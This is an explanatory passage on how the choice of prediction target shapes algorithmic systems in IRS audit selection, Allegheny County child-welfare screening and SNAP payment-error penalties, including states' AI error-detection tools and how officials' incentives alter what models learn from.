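Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, trained models on three quarters of about 71,900 random audits from 2010 to 2014 and tested them on the rest. Some models predicted whether a return understated the tax owed by more than $200, the natural target for an agency that wants to avoid fruitless audits. Others predicted how many dollars of tax the return understated. Each model ranked all taxpayers, and the researchers simulated auditing the top 0.644%, or about 1.125 million returns, to match the average audit rate of those years.

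| Model | Target | Tax found per year | Fruitless audits | Cost to the IRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model, similar to the IRS's older method | Any error over $200 | $6.07 billion | 12.8% | $0.21 billion |
| Random forest (a combination of many decision trees) | Any error over $200 | $3.05 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion |
| Random forest | Dollars | $10.22 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion |
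| Perfect knowledge | Dollars | $29.40 billion | 0% | $0.33 billion |

The two random forests used the same data. The one that predicted whether there was any error concentrated audits on people with lower-middle and middle incomes and selected nobody in the top fifth. Under the one that predicted dollars, audit rates rose almost steadily with income, much as they would with perfect knowledge.

The random audits also show that richer people are more likely to understate their tax, but individual errors are harder to predict at high incomes. A model designed to be right as often as possible therefore selects the returns with the highest predicted chance of an error, even if the errors are small. Suppose one return has a 95% chance of a $2,500 error and another has a 60% chance of a $40,000 error. Auditing the first is less likely to be fruitless, but the second is worth about ten times as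 much on average ($24,000 against $2,375).

The error model would put about 39,000 people a year through an audit that found nothing significant, compared with about 262,000 for the dollar model. Someone who thinks a needless audit is a serious harm could reasonably prefer the error model, even though it recovers $7 billion less and leaves the rich alone.

Changing the target also worked better than adding fairness rules to the old one. When Black and colleagues made the random forest trained to find errors meet three standard definitions of equal treatment across income groups, the tax it found fell to between $0.53 billion and $2.75 billion.

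But audits of the richest tenth can cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest ones. The researchers replaced the limit on the number of audits with a budget of $125 million and chose the returns with the highest ratio of predicted gain to cost. The audits then fell almost entirely on lower-income people, whichever model made the predictions. Audits chosen with the dollar model found $21.1 billion, more than twice that model's earlier total, presumably because the budget covered many more audits when each was cheap.

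Those audits are cheap partly because the IRS audits many low earners by letter and treats a failure to reply as an admission. Black and colleagues cite a study of audits by letter over one tax credit, in which up to 75% of those audited lost because the letter never arrived, they did not reply or their reply was insufficient. As with a refused benefit advance, a finding against someone may show only that they did not produce the right papers.

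### Wrongly claimed credits, or all unpaid tax?

The IRS does not record taxpayers' race, so Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, estimated it from names and neighbourhoods for about 148 million returns from 2014. They used two formulas that err in opposite directions, and checked them against North Carolina voter records in which people had stated their race. They found that the IRS had audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

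Much of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports workers on low and middle incomes. Rouse reports in *Who Gets Audited By The IRS?* that Black taxpayers made up 21% of claimants but 43% of the claimants audited, so the higher number of Black claimants explains only part of the overall gap. In the main breakdown by Elzayn and colleagues, racial differences in audit rates among claimants account for 70% to 73% of the gap, though other ways of dividing it up give 32% to 83%.

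The main IRS programme for auditing EITC claimants looks for refundable credits that people should not have received. The government pays refundable credits even to people who owe no tax. The agency could instead look for all underreported tax, including tax on hidden income. Elzayn and colleagues used data from random audits of EITC claimants to simulate both approaches, keeping the overall audit rate at about 1.45%, the actual rate.

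| How the IRS picks claimants | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual audits for 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Credit overclaims, with perfect knowledge | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Total underreporting, with perfect knowledge | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the target reverses the gap because the two targets lead to the selection of returns with different mistakes. With perfect knowledge, 80% of the returns picked for credit overclaims list a child whom the taxpayer may not claim, compared with 27% of those picked for total underreporting. Hidden business income appears in 27% of the returns picked for credit overclaims and 86% of those picked for total underreporting.

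Black claimants more often make mistakes about which children they can claim. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that this is partly because fewer Black parents are married, and the rules stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child even if they help support that child. The largest sums come from people with substantial business income who hide so much of it that they appear to qualify for the credit, and they are disproportionately not Black. The credit's maximum value also limits how much someone can wrongly claim, but no such limit applies to hidden income.

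The objective explains only part of the racial gap in audit rates. The actual gap is 1.96 percentage points, and perfect knowledge of credit overclaims would still produce a gap of 1.08 points, which suggests that the objective alone could account for a little over half. Errors in predicting overclaims raise the simulated gap to 1.75 points. One possible source of these errors is birth records, which more often lack the father's details for children claimed by Black taxpayers. This breakdown is approximate because the IRS's selection methods are confidential, although the simulated credit model comes close to the real audit rates.

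If the IRS switched to predicting total underreporting, its audits would cost more on average. The share involving claimants with substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93%, and those audits cost about $370 each, compared with $23 for other claimants. But the average amount found per return would rise by far more than the cost, from $5,952 to $10,164. The IRS may still have too few experienced examiners to make the switch quickly. Congress does not require the agency to put credit overclaims first, so the agency can largely choose the target itself.

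### Fewer random audits

Random audits made these comparisons possible, but they are an inefficient way to collect tax. Henderson and colleagues tested whether the IRS could use one set of audits both to recover money and to measure how much goes unpaid. They treated the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population. Each method for selecting audits picked 600 returns a year, and most then learned from the results.

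A method that always picked the returns with the highest predicted risk found $43.6 million over the period, but its estimate of average underreporting was off by 16.4%. The researchers' method sorts returns into bands by predicted risk and gives the riskier bands a higher chance of selection. It then draws returns at random within each band and weights the results. It found $41.5 million, and its estimates were off by 0.4% on average.

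But the new method's estimates varied widely around that average, with a standard deviation of 31%, so a single estimate could easily be a third too high or too low. Estimates from purely random selection had a standard deviation of 14.7%, but the audits selected that way found only $12.7 million, and 53% of them found nothing significant.

The IRS has moved in a similar direction while cutting the number of research audits. GAO gives approximate sample sizes for each tax year:

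| Tax year | Research audits | How the IRS picked them |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 45,000 | Random draws within groups |
| 2015 | 14,200 | Random draws within groups |
| 2016 | 3,400 | A reduced sample, to save money |
| 2019 | 8,000 | Half by the old method, half with AI models |
| 2020 | 1,500 | With AI models only |
| 2021 | 4,000 | With AI models only |

Every return had a chance of selection for only 1,500 of the 4,000 audits for 2021, although the models helped define the groups. The other 2,500 audits went to returns with a high predicted tax change. The new samples also include fewer than 500 EITC returns a year, down from more than 2,500, so repeating the study of racial disparities on recent data would be much harder.

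The IRS is considering adding data from ordinary audits to its estimates to make up for the smaller samples. That would bring back the selective labels problem unless the agency can correct for how it chose those audits. GAO also found that the IRS had dropped the old sampling method before it finished documenting the new one or planned how to evaluate it.

It is unclear whether the IRS is still running random audits at the same scale in 2026. IRS officials had told GAO they expected to keep the sample at 4,000, and federal rules on measuring improper payments effectively require some research audits of EITC claims. *The State of Federal Tax Administration in 2026* (Holtzblatt, 2026) still refers to future studies of unpaid tax, but warns that they will come too late to show how people use the new deductions for tips and overtime before those expire in 2028. The IRS had lost 19% of its staff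 by October 2025. Its enforcement arm is due to lose about 5,000 more people, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*.

In response to the findings on race, then-commissioner Danny Werfel wrote to Senator Ron Wyden in September 2023 that the IRS would substantially reduce audits by mail that focused on certain refundable credits. But Kiplinger's *Fewer IRS Audits Doesn't Mean It's a Tax Cheat Free-For-All* predicts that the IRS will pursue refundable credits because audits by mail are cheap. If so, budget cuts could undo some of the promised reduction.

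### Another report, or removal from home?

The IRS can find out, with some effort, how much tax a person owed. Child protection agencies have no such way to measure harm to a child, so a model must predict something else. Such choices often get little ethical scrutiny. Passi and Barocas spent six months with a company's data science team for *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019) and found that people negotiated what to predict as they went along, rarely considering ethics explicitly.

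In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, the developers did explain their choice. The county runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, and its staff decide which reports to investigate. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given staff a score from 1 to 20 for each report, based on county records of everyone named in it, including welfare, jail and mental health records. The tool does not use the allegation itself, so it may recognise long-term risk but miss an emergency.

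*A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool that originally predicted whether the county would remove a child from home within two years if it investigated, and whether someone would report the child again if it did not. Before the county had the tool, 53% of the children it chose not to investigate had another report within two years, while it removed 13% of those it did investigate.

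The second target, whether a family would be reported again, was never widely adopted. People report a family again for many reasons, and a county review found that the score was a poor guide to which reports deserved investigation. Pennsylvania had also required more kinds of people to report suspected abuse, starting at the end of 2014. Reports increased as a result, so a model trained on older data would have underestimated the chance of another report, even if children were no worse off.

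The developers preferred to predict removal because it is directly observable and, in their view, a good proxy for severe maltreatment. They also preferred it because hotline staff do not decide on removals, so staff cannot make the model look accurate simply by agreeing with it.

The second reason is sound but limited. Hotline staff still decide which families get investigated, and an investigation gives other officials an opportunity to remove a child. The model learned only from investigated reports, which made up 46,503 of the 76,964 records, so it has a selective labels problem too.

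Critics object more fundamentally that predicting removal is not the same as predicting harm. In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the political scientist Virginia Eubanks argues that the tool predicts what the community, the agency and the courts will do, not which children will be abused. If officials remove children from poor families more readily, the model will learn to give those families higher scores. Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that poor families could also get higher scores because the government keeps more data about them.

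The developers themselves propose a useful "oracle test" for such objections. If a concern would remain even with perfect predictions, it is about something other than the model's statistical properties, and better modelling won't resolve it. Eubanks's objection would remain, because a perfect forecast of removals would also forecast every unjustified removal and miss every abused child whom officials left at home.

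Staff sometimes depart from the score. At first, a score of 18 or more meant a "mandatory" investigation, but supervisors could override it. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found that staff were less likely to follow the tool when it displayed a wrongly calculated score. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues found that the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children was 9%, and would have been 20% if the algorithm had decided alone. Both results suggest that human judgement can limit the damage from a poor score, but neither shows which investigations protected a child.

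When the developers began to rebuild the tool in 2017, they found they had overstated its accuracy, mainly because they had put siblings from the same report in both the training and the test data. After they corrected this, a copy of the original model gave top-quarter scores to 54% of the children whom the county later removed. The best new model raised this to 61%, with slightly fewer false positives. But these models still predicted removal, so the rebuild did not address the critics' objections.

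### Five reports in reverse order

Suppose a county receives these five invented reports and has time to investigate two of them:

| Report | What the county knows | Chance of another report if nobody investigates | Chance of removal if somebody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A neighbour who is feuding with the parents has called four times | 80% | 2% |
| B | A school complains about repeated absences | 65% | 5% |
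| C | A teacher saw bruises, and the family has almost no county records | 50% | 10% |
| D | A parent has just left jail and has no stable housing | 35% | 20% |
| E | A newborn's older brother is already in foster care | 20% | 40% |

A county investigates the two reports that its model ranks highest. If the model predicts whether a child will be reported again, it ranks five reports A, B, C, D, E, and the county investigates A and B. If it instead predicts whether the child will be removed from home, the order is reversed and the county investigates E and D. Both models could be perfectly accurate, but the county would not investigate report C under either one, even if somebody is hurting that child.

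## What happens when a law sets the error rate that agencies must reduce?

The IRS can largely choose what its audit models predict. In the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income Americans buy food, Congress has attached a financial penalty to errors that fit one definition, and some states are now buying AI systems to find them.

SNAP paid $95.8 billion to 42.4 million people in fiscal year 2025, which ran from October 2024 to September 2025. States decide who qualifies and how much each household gets, but the federal government has always paid for the benefits. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which President Trump signed on 4 July 2025, will make each state pay a share that depends on its payment error rate, starting in October 2027. The table gives the permanent scale and the number of states at each level in fiscal 2025, according to Brookings' *SNAP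 payment error rates by state, FY 2003–25* (2026).

| Payment error rate | State's share of benefits | States at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% | 9 |
| 6% to just under 8% | 5% | 6 |
| 8% to just under 10% | 10% | 16 |
| 10% or more | 15% | 19, of which 6 are exempt at first |

For the first year, a state can use its error rate from fiscal 2025 or 2026, whichever is lower. The second year's share depends only on the 2026 rate, and each later year's share depends on the rate from three years earlier. States with rates above about 13.3% get a temporary exemption.

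A 15% share would cost California about $1.9 billion a year. The steps between levels are also steep. A state that pays out $1 billion a year owes $50 million at an error rate of 7.99% and $100 million at 8%, although those rates differ by only $100,000 in errors.

### How the government calculates the rate

State reviewers investigate a random sample of households that receive SNAP, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) re-checks some of their cases. For each household, the reviewers compare the monthly benefit it received with the benefit it should have received. The rate is then

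payment error rate = total counted errors / total benefits paid.

If an eligible household's payment was wrong by more than $58, the whole error counts toward the error rate, while errors of $58 or less are ignored. If the household was not eligible, its entire benefit counts, however small.

The error rate adds underpayments to overpayments instead of subtracting them. The Food Research & Action Center (FRAC), an anti-hunger group, gives the example of a state that issues $10 million in benefits in a month. The state pays $200,000 to ineligible households, overpays eligible ones by $300,000 and underpays others by $100,000. These errors total $600,000, so the error rate is 6%, whereas subtracting the underpayments would give 4% (FRAC, 2026).

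The national error rate for fiscal 2025 was 10.62%, or $10.1 billion, according to USDA (2026). This includes underpayments and honest mistakes by claimants and officials, so it is not an estimate of fraud. *SNAP Includes Extensive Payment Accuracy System*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), points out that since 2022 reviewers have also counted the whole benefit as overpaid after certain procedural errors, even if the household was eligible and received the right amount. CBPP is a research group that opposes the new cost sharing.

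The tolerance has also changed over the years. According to the USDA's list of thresholds, it was $5 from 1979 to 1999, $50 in 2012, $37 in 2014 and $58 in 2026. A household underpaid by $45 a month would have added to its state's error rate in 2021, when the tolerance was $39, but not in 2022, when it was $48.

### Families who should have been accepted

The payment error rate leaves out eligible families whom a state wrongly refuses, because reviewers sample only households that receive benefits. Suppose a state pays 1,000 households $300 each and makes $30,000 in counted errors, for a rate of 10%. If it also wrongly turns away 20 families who should have received $300 each, its rate is still 10%. Counting the $6,000 those families lost would raise the rate to about 12%.

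The government also reviews refusals, but it reports errors in them separately, as the case and procedural error rate. This rate covers households whose benefits a state denied, suspended or ended, and it does not affect a state's share of benefit costs. The national rate rose from 23% in fiscal 2016 to 44.5% in fiscal 2023, according to USDA's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*.

A late or unclear letter also counts as an error, even if the decision was right, so the error rate does not mean that states unjustly refuse nearly half of these families. In fiscal 2023, the decision itself was wrong in 17% of cases.

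The two rates can be very different in the same state. The table compares them for five states in fiscal 2024, using figures from Corinth's *Paying for Payment Errors* (2026) and USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025). The last column applies the permanent scale to that year's rates.

| State | Payment error rate | Case and procedural error rate | Share of benefits the state would owe |
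|---|---|---|---|
| South Dakota | 3.28% | 7.07% | 0% |
| Utah | 5.74% | 67.15% | 0% |
| Michigan | 9.53% | 49.83% | 10% |
| Massachusetts | 14.10% | 21.08% | 15% |
| Georgia | 15.65% | 82.30% | 15% |

Utah would owe nothing even though it made some kind of mistake in two thirds of its refusals and terminations, while Massachusetts, which made far fewer mistakes, would pay the maximum.

Some refusals of eligible families do not count as errors in either rate. If a state starts asking for more documents and an eligible applicant cannot supply them in time, the refusal may follow the rules exactly.

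### Which households make a state's rate worse

Kevin Corinth, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that favours free markets, shows that the rate gives states a more complicated incentive than critics often conclude. They say it rewards states for shrinking the programme. His example has a million households, but to keep the arithmetic simple, the table uses the state with 1,000 households described above. Each row makes one change to that state.

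| Change | Counted errors | Benefits paid | Payment error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30,000 | $300,000 | 10.000% |
| Overpay one household by $58 | $30,000 | $300,058 | 9.998% |
| Overpay one household by $100 | $30,100 | $300,100 | 10.030% |
| Underpay one household by $100 | $30,100 | $299,900 | 10.037% |
| Enrol a household with an expected error of $15 | $30,015 | $300,300 | 9.995% |
| Enrol a household with an expected error of $60 | $30,060 | $300,300 | 10.010% |
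| Wrongly remove a household that was paid correctly | $30,000 | $299,700 | 10.010% |

Underpaying a household raises the error rate slightly more than overpaying it by the same amount, because an underpayment reduces the total paid. For the same reason, the payment that produces the lowest rate is $58 more than the household is due. States can't lawfully overpay on purpose, and one household barely affects the rate, but a state that has to guess can expect a lower rate if it guesses high.

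Corinth proposes dividing by the benefits that households should have received. Both $100 mistakes would then give a rate of 10.033%. In a follow-up for AEI, *How Fixing SNAP's Payment Error Rate Formula Would Change State Cost Shares*, he notes that overpayments exceeded underpayments in every state in fiscal 2025, so the correction would tend to raise states' rates. The corrected rate would still leave out wrongful refusals.

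The enrolment rows matter more for who gets food aid. Adding a household lowers the state's error rate if the household's expected error, as a share of its benefit, is below the current rate. If the benefit is $300 and the rate is 10%, the expected error must be below $30. A state therefore lowers its rate by enrolling families whose eligibility is easy to establish, and raises it by wrongly removing them.

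Suppose the only doubt about a family is whether it qualifies for $300 or for nothing. If an official is 95% sure that it qualifies, the expected error is 5% of $300, or $15, so enrolling the family should lower the state's error rate. If the official is only 80% sure, the expected error is $60 and enrolling the family should raise the rate, even though the family is four times as likely to be eligible as not. An official could easily be this unsure about someone like Dana, who has two payments from a café owner and no payslips.

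This amounts to a threshold for refusing people, like the flagging thresholds for Dana's agency. A state that cared only about its error rate would turn away any applicant with more than a 10% chance of being ineligible. An agency would choose that threshold if it thought paying an ineligible household was nine times as bad as refusing an eligible one. This ratio follows from the state's current error rate, without anyone setting it directly, and becomes harsher as that rate falls. At an error rate of 6%, it is almost 16 to 1.

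Officials are not supposed to refuse a family because its case is awkward, and they can investigate to reduce their doubt. If an hour's work raises their confidence from 80% to 95%, the family becomes worth enrolling. But the same law cuts the federal share of states' administrative costs from 50% to 25% from October 2026. That makes the hour more expensive for a state, while asking the applicant for another document costs it much less.

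### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

A warning known as Campbell's law applies to measures like this one. In the 1970s, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more officials rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. His examples included school test scores and the share of crimes that police report as solved.

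In 1975, while writing about the money supply, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government uses it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Goodhart's law can apply even when no one cheats. A low payment error rate may once have been a fair sign of a well-run office. If states now lower the rate by asking for so many documents that people with complicated lives give up, the rate becomes a poorer sign of good administration, even though every figure is accurate.

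The tolerance gives states another way to improve the error rate without helping many people. *Is This Working?*, a guide from U.S. Digital Response, a non-profit that helps governments with technology, advises states to focus on errors outside the tolerance and on wholly ineligible cases, since only these count toward the rate. That is sensible for a state facing a large bill, but it favors some corrections that help families less. Reducing a monthly underpayment from $60 to $55 takes $60 off the counted errors, though the family gains only $60 a year. Correcting a $55 underpayment in full would give a family $660 a year but take nothing off the counted errors, because the underpayment was already within the tolerance.

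Campbell's law is about pressure on the people who produce the figure. State employees do the first review of each sampled case, and the state now has millions of dollars at stake in what they find. Suppose a reviewer finds a $40 discrepancy, sees that it is below the tolerance and stops looking. A second $40 discrepancy then goes unrecorded, and an $80 error disappears from the rate. The USDA inspector general's audit, *FNS Quality Control Process for SNAP Error Rate*, recommended that reviewers account for all discrepancies before they apply the tolerance. The federal re-check is a safeguard, because USDA adjusts a state's rate if its own findings differ.

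The exemption for rates above 13.33% gives some states an incentive to make more errors, because a state at 12% could avoid the first two years of payments by getting worse. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes and spending, alleges in *Congress Should Use Reconciliation to Crack Down on Food Stamp Waste* that some states, including New Mexico, are gaming the exemption. New Mexico's rate did rise from 14.61% to 16.81% in fiscal 2025, but that is weak evidence, since the law took effect less than three months before the year ended. The association of state agencies likewise says that the 2025 rates mostly reflect how states worked before the law (APHSA, 2026).

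Both laws describe tendencies and don't predict how large the distortion will be. In SNAP, some of the pressure also works as Congress intended, by giving states a reason to pay families the right amount.

### Buying a model to find payment errors

Michigan's system, MiCARA, reviews cases before the state approves them. According to the state, it combines AI with fixed rules and flags possible errors for staff, who make every eligibility decision. States Newsroom's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reports that the software runs on Google's Vertex AI platform.

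David Knezek, the chief operating officer of Michigan's health and human services department, told state senators in March 2026 that the tool would focus on the cases most likely to produce a payment error. He also said it could target those "most likely for fraud", which is a different goal because most payment errors are not fraud.

Knezek added that households of one or two people have the most errors, while larger households have the biggest errors in dollars. The payment error rate is a share of dollars, so a state that wants to lower it has a reason to look harder at larger households. The IRS also had to choose between counting errors and counting money.

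The tool has few published results. Knezek, quoted in Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026), said that Michigan had used it for 17,500 reviews in three months and that in about 1,500 reviews it had caught more than $150,000 in "potential payment errors". Blake's Newsweek report, *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, gives the $150,000 alongside all 17,500 reviews, which would mean less than $9 in potential errors per review instead of about $100.

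Even the $100 figure is hard to interpret, because Michigan has not disclosed how often the tool flags a case wrongly. At the state's error rate of 9.89%, a randomly chosen household with a $300 benefit would have about $30 in counted errors on average. The tool may therefore be good at finding cases with large errors, but some of the potential errors may be false alarms.

In July 2026, the American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan asked the state for the missing evidence in a letter titled *Michigan's Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications*. The group requested test results, records of inaccurate outputs, error rates for applicants with limited English, and figures on how many reviewed applications ended in approval, refusal or a changed amount. It also asked whether Michigan had sought the federal approval that, according to the letter, USDA requires before a state uses machine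 learning to assess SNAP benefits. These questions are reasonable because an earlier state system wrongly accused about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud.

Nevada bought its system from the software company SAS for about $1 million. The system scores households each month by the likelihood of an error and the money at stake, so staff can review the riskiest first. In the first two months, staff identified $130,000 in monthly overpayments, according to SAS.

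Nevada's rate was 6.22% in fiscal 2025, just above the 6% line, and SAS puts the possible cost to the state at $52 million. If $52 million is 5% of Nevada's annual benefits, the state pays out about $87 million a month, and correcting $130,000 of overpayments would lower its rate by around 0.15 percentage points. That would help, but the rate would still be slightly above 6%. A Nevada official hoped that the software and more frequent income checks together could cut the rate by "up to two percent".

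SAS gave no matching figure for underpayments. Nevada says the system has not led to wrongful refusals or delays. Checking this would require a sample of the cases that staff closed or reduced after the system flagged them, and neither the state nor SAS has reported one.

Other states are following. According to Blake, West Virginia has spent nearly $900,000 on the same product and expects it to be fully working by early 2027. Florida's legislature set aside $4 million for AI to find SNAP errors. Garcia reported in *Florida may hire an AI vendor to help decide which hungry families* that Republican leaders added the money just before finalising the state budget. Seven members of Congress later objected that the technology was "relatively unproven". More broadly, advocates told Axios that they saw little evidence of safeguards (*States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*,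 2026).

### What these models can learn from

SAS promises a "continuous model learning and training cycle" as new data arrive each month, which sounds like monthly retraining. The company does not specify in its announcement where the outcome labels come from. If they come from cases that staff reviewed because of a high score, the model has the selective labels problem. Using labels from the random reviews behind the official error rate would avoid this problem, at least among households that receive SNAP.

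Those random reviews are a better source of labels than most agencies have, but they covered only about 45,500 cases nationwide in fiscal 2023, an average of fewer than 1,000 per state. The reviews also leave out eligible families that a state turned away, however large the sample, so a model trained on them cannot learn to recognise such families.

Researchers outside government have a further problem because the public data are incomplete. The Better Government Lab's *Reducing SNAP Error Rates* (2026) used the public version of the review data from 2017 to 2023 to predict which households have payment errors. That version leaves out households found to be wholly ineligible, whose entire benefit counts as an error, so a model trained on it cannot learn to find some of the most expensive mistakes. States hold the complete records for their own cases.

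Within those limits, the analysis found that households at or near the maximum benefit tended to have more counted errors, while households with small benefits tended to have errors below the tolerance. Self-employed people often had small errors, but they had fewer errors above the tolerance than people with ordinary jobs. Training a model to reduce the official rate could therefore lead it to pass over self-employed people, even though their payments are often slightly wrong.

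Another useful predictor was the share of its income that a household spent on housing, which may reveal unreported income or an unreported household member. A family whose rent takes nearly all its declared income might have an undeclared job, or it might just be very poor. The maximum benefit likewise goes to households with very little income. Corinth suggests that states could lower their error rates by enrolling needy families who clearly qualify for large benefits. That may be right for families whose circumstances are easy to prove, but judging by the model's findings, others in great need would probably attract extra checks. The analysts recommend testing any such rule for bias before using it.

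### Has the error rate pushed families off food aid?

The number of households receiving SNAP fell by 9.9% between June 2025 and April 2026, while unemployment rose slightly. By August, enrolment had dropped by more than 13% in 12 months, much faster than the government had estimated, according to PBS News' *Enrollment in SNAP grocery aid is dropping faster than expected* (2026). Arizona's caseload halved. The state had set out to get its error rate below 6%, partly by demanding more documents and checking incomes more often.

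Arizona's experience fits the theory that the new incentive drove people out. Corinth tested this theory nationally using the law's temporary rules, which gave some states much more reason than others to lower their rates in fiscal 2026. States between 6% and 13.33% could save money in both of the first two years by lowering their rates. Those below 6% were already safe for the first year, and those above 13.33% stood to gain by staying there. He grouped states by their fiscal 2024 rates, the latest official figures available to them during the period.

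| Payment error rate in fiscal 2024 | Incentive to reduce it | States (including Washington, D.C.) | Average change in caseload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | Weak | 8 | −7.0% |
| 6% to 13.33% | Strong | 33 | −10.3% (−9.0% without Arizona) |
| Above 13.33% | None | 10 | −7.2% |

The differences were not statistically significant. When Corinth gave larger states more weight, the differences disappeared, and if anything the states with no incentive had the biggest falls.

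This is evidence that states did not simply cut their rolls in proportion to the money at stake. But, as Corinth acknowledges, it cannot rule out an effect that all states share. Every state will eventually face the permanent scale, and officials may have tightened their procedures without working out which temporary rule applied to them. Among 39 states that answered a survey by their association, 74% had revised their interviews and added probing questions.

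The total caseload is also an indirect test of the harm the formula makes most likely. It can stay the same if a state enrols more families with simple cases while turning away eligible families with complicated ones. The rate at which states wrongly refuse people would be better evidence, but the fiscal 2024 refusal figures predate the law.

Other parts of the law probably explain some of the decline. The law extended work requirements to people aged 55 to 64 and to parents of older children, and ended eligibility for some refugees. Angela Rachidi, also of AEI, argues in *Understanding the Recent Declines in SNAP Participation* (2026) that participation was due to fall anyway and that the law's policies are only part of the reason. Corinth agrees that caseloads were already declining modestly, but finds that the decline sped up in October 2025.

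### How much of a state's rate is luck

USDA estimates each state's error rate from a sample, so the result depends partly on which households happen to be sampled. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026), in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance*, found that the average standard error in fiscal 2023 was about 1.1 percentage points, which makes a typical 95% confidence interval 4.4 points wide. That is wider than the middle steps of the cost-sharing scale, which each span 2 points.

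Illinois had an estimated rate of 9.91% that year, with a standard error of 1.00 percentage points. If 9.91% was its true rate, a new sample would have had a 51% chance of putting the state in the 10% tier and a 46% chance of putting it in the 15% tier. Colorado could have landed in any of the four tiers, with a 1% chance of paying nothing, a 29% chance of paying a 5% share, a 57% chance of paying 10%, and a 12% chance of paying 15%. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts because they treat each state's estimate as its true rate and leave out some uncertainty from incomplete reviews.

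USDA's older penalty system, which still exists, deals with this more fairly. Under that system, a state is liable only if the lower end of its confidence interval is more than 5% above the national rate for two years running. The new cost share uses only the central estimate.

Bauer and Schanzenbach argue that a state's cost share is random enough to weaken the incentive to improve. They also find that changes in a state's rate do not persist. But the rates are fairly stable from year to year. In Corinth's figures, differences in fiscal 2024 rates explain 76% of the variation between states in 2025, and 77% of states' rates changed by less than 2 percentage points. So the rate separates well-run programmes from badly run ones to some degree, even if it cannot reliably place a state within a 2-point band.

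Reducing errors also lowers what a state pays on average. With a standard error of 1.1 points and the permanent scale, a state whose true rate is 9.9% can expect to pay about 12.1% of its benefits. If it reduces its true rate to 7.9%, it can expect to pay about 7.2%. But the state would still have a 46% chance of paying a 10% or 15% share in any one year, which is a serious problem if it must balance its budget annually. Averaging three years of results would reduce the uncertainty, but the typical confidence interval would still be about 2.5 points wide.

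Chance also makes it harder to judge an AI system by a state's official rate. If Nevada's rate falls by half a point after the state installs the SAS software, the software may not have caused the drop.

### The case for keeping the measure

Rachidi defends the law in AEI's *Why Congress Shouldn't Change SNAP's New Payment Error Approach* (2026). She argues that the debate about state budgets has overlooked low-income households, the people most affected by improper payments, and that much of the error comes from mistakes that claimants and officials could correct. Families have less to eat when they are underpaid and may have to pay money back when they are overpaid. USDA says the law finally gives mismanagement a financial consequence. Until now, a state could make billions of dollars in errors with federal money and face a much smaller penalty at worst.

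Her argument about households is a good reason to measure and reduce payment errors. It applies at least as strongly to an eligible family that gets nothing, but the cost share gives states no direct reason to avoid that mistake.

CBPP's main objection, in *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance*, is that states that can't afford their share may take benefits away from people who need them or leave the programme altogether. Alabama has said the cost could cause it to leave. CBPP also considers it unfair that states with the highest error rates get more time. Bauer and Schanzenbach want Congress to repeal the cost share and return to full federal funding. Organisations representing governors, state legislatures and cities have asked for a delay until fiscal 2030.

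A narrower reform would penalize wrongful refusals as well. The Better Government Lab notes that a change to federal rules proposed in 2023 would have addressed the lack of such penalties. The existing error rate for refusals would be a poor basis for a penalty, because a badly worded letter counts as much as a wrong decision. But USDA's reviewers already record separately whether each decision was accurate, so Congress could base a penalty on that alone.

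## How can politicians and managers change what a system learns?

When Congress passed a law attaching a financial cost to one kind of SNAP error, it probably changed what states' AI systems will learn. Officials can have a similar effect less publicly. If a manager sets a target for fraud findings, or a minister stops funding random checks, the next model will learn from different records even though nobody has changed the software.

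This can amount to capture of the signal, where people with a stake in what a system learns control the outcome labels or how staff collect them. The table lists six ways this could happen at the fictional agency that handled Dana's rent claim.

| Route | What happens at the agency | What a retrained model would absorb |
|---|---|---|
| Redefining the bad outcome | Ministers decide that any undeclared payment is fraud, even a repaid loan | Borrowing between friends predicts fraud |
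| Rewarding staff for certain findings | Officials must refuse 15 of every 100 claims they check, though only 10 are wrong | At least a third of the "wrong" claims are correct ones, probably from people who struggle to produce papers |
| Recording selectively | Officials stop entering the underpayments they find | Underpaid claimants look as if nothing went wrong |
| Ending the measurement | The agency cancels its random checks | Errors in low-scoring claims vanish from the data |
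| Overriding the recommendation | Managers order officials to refuse some claims that the model rated safe | Safe claims carry the same label as wrong ones |
| Paying contractors by result | A company earns a fee for every refusal that nobody overturns | Refusals count as correct when the claimant gives up |

Politicians and managers can change what a system learns without bad intent. The IRS cut its research audits to save money, and lost evidence about errors that its ordinary audits miss.

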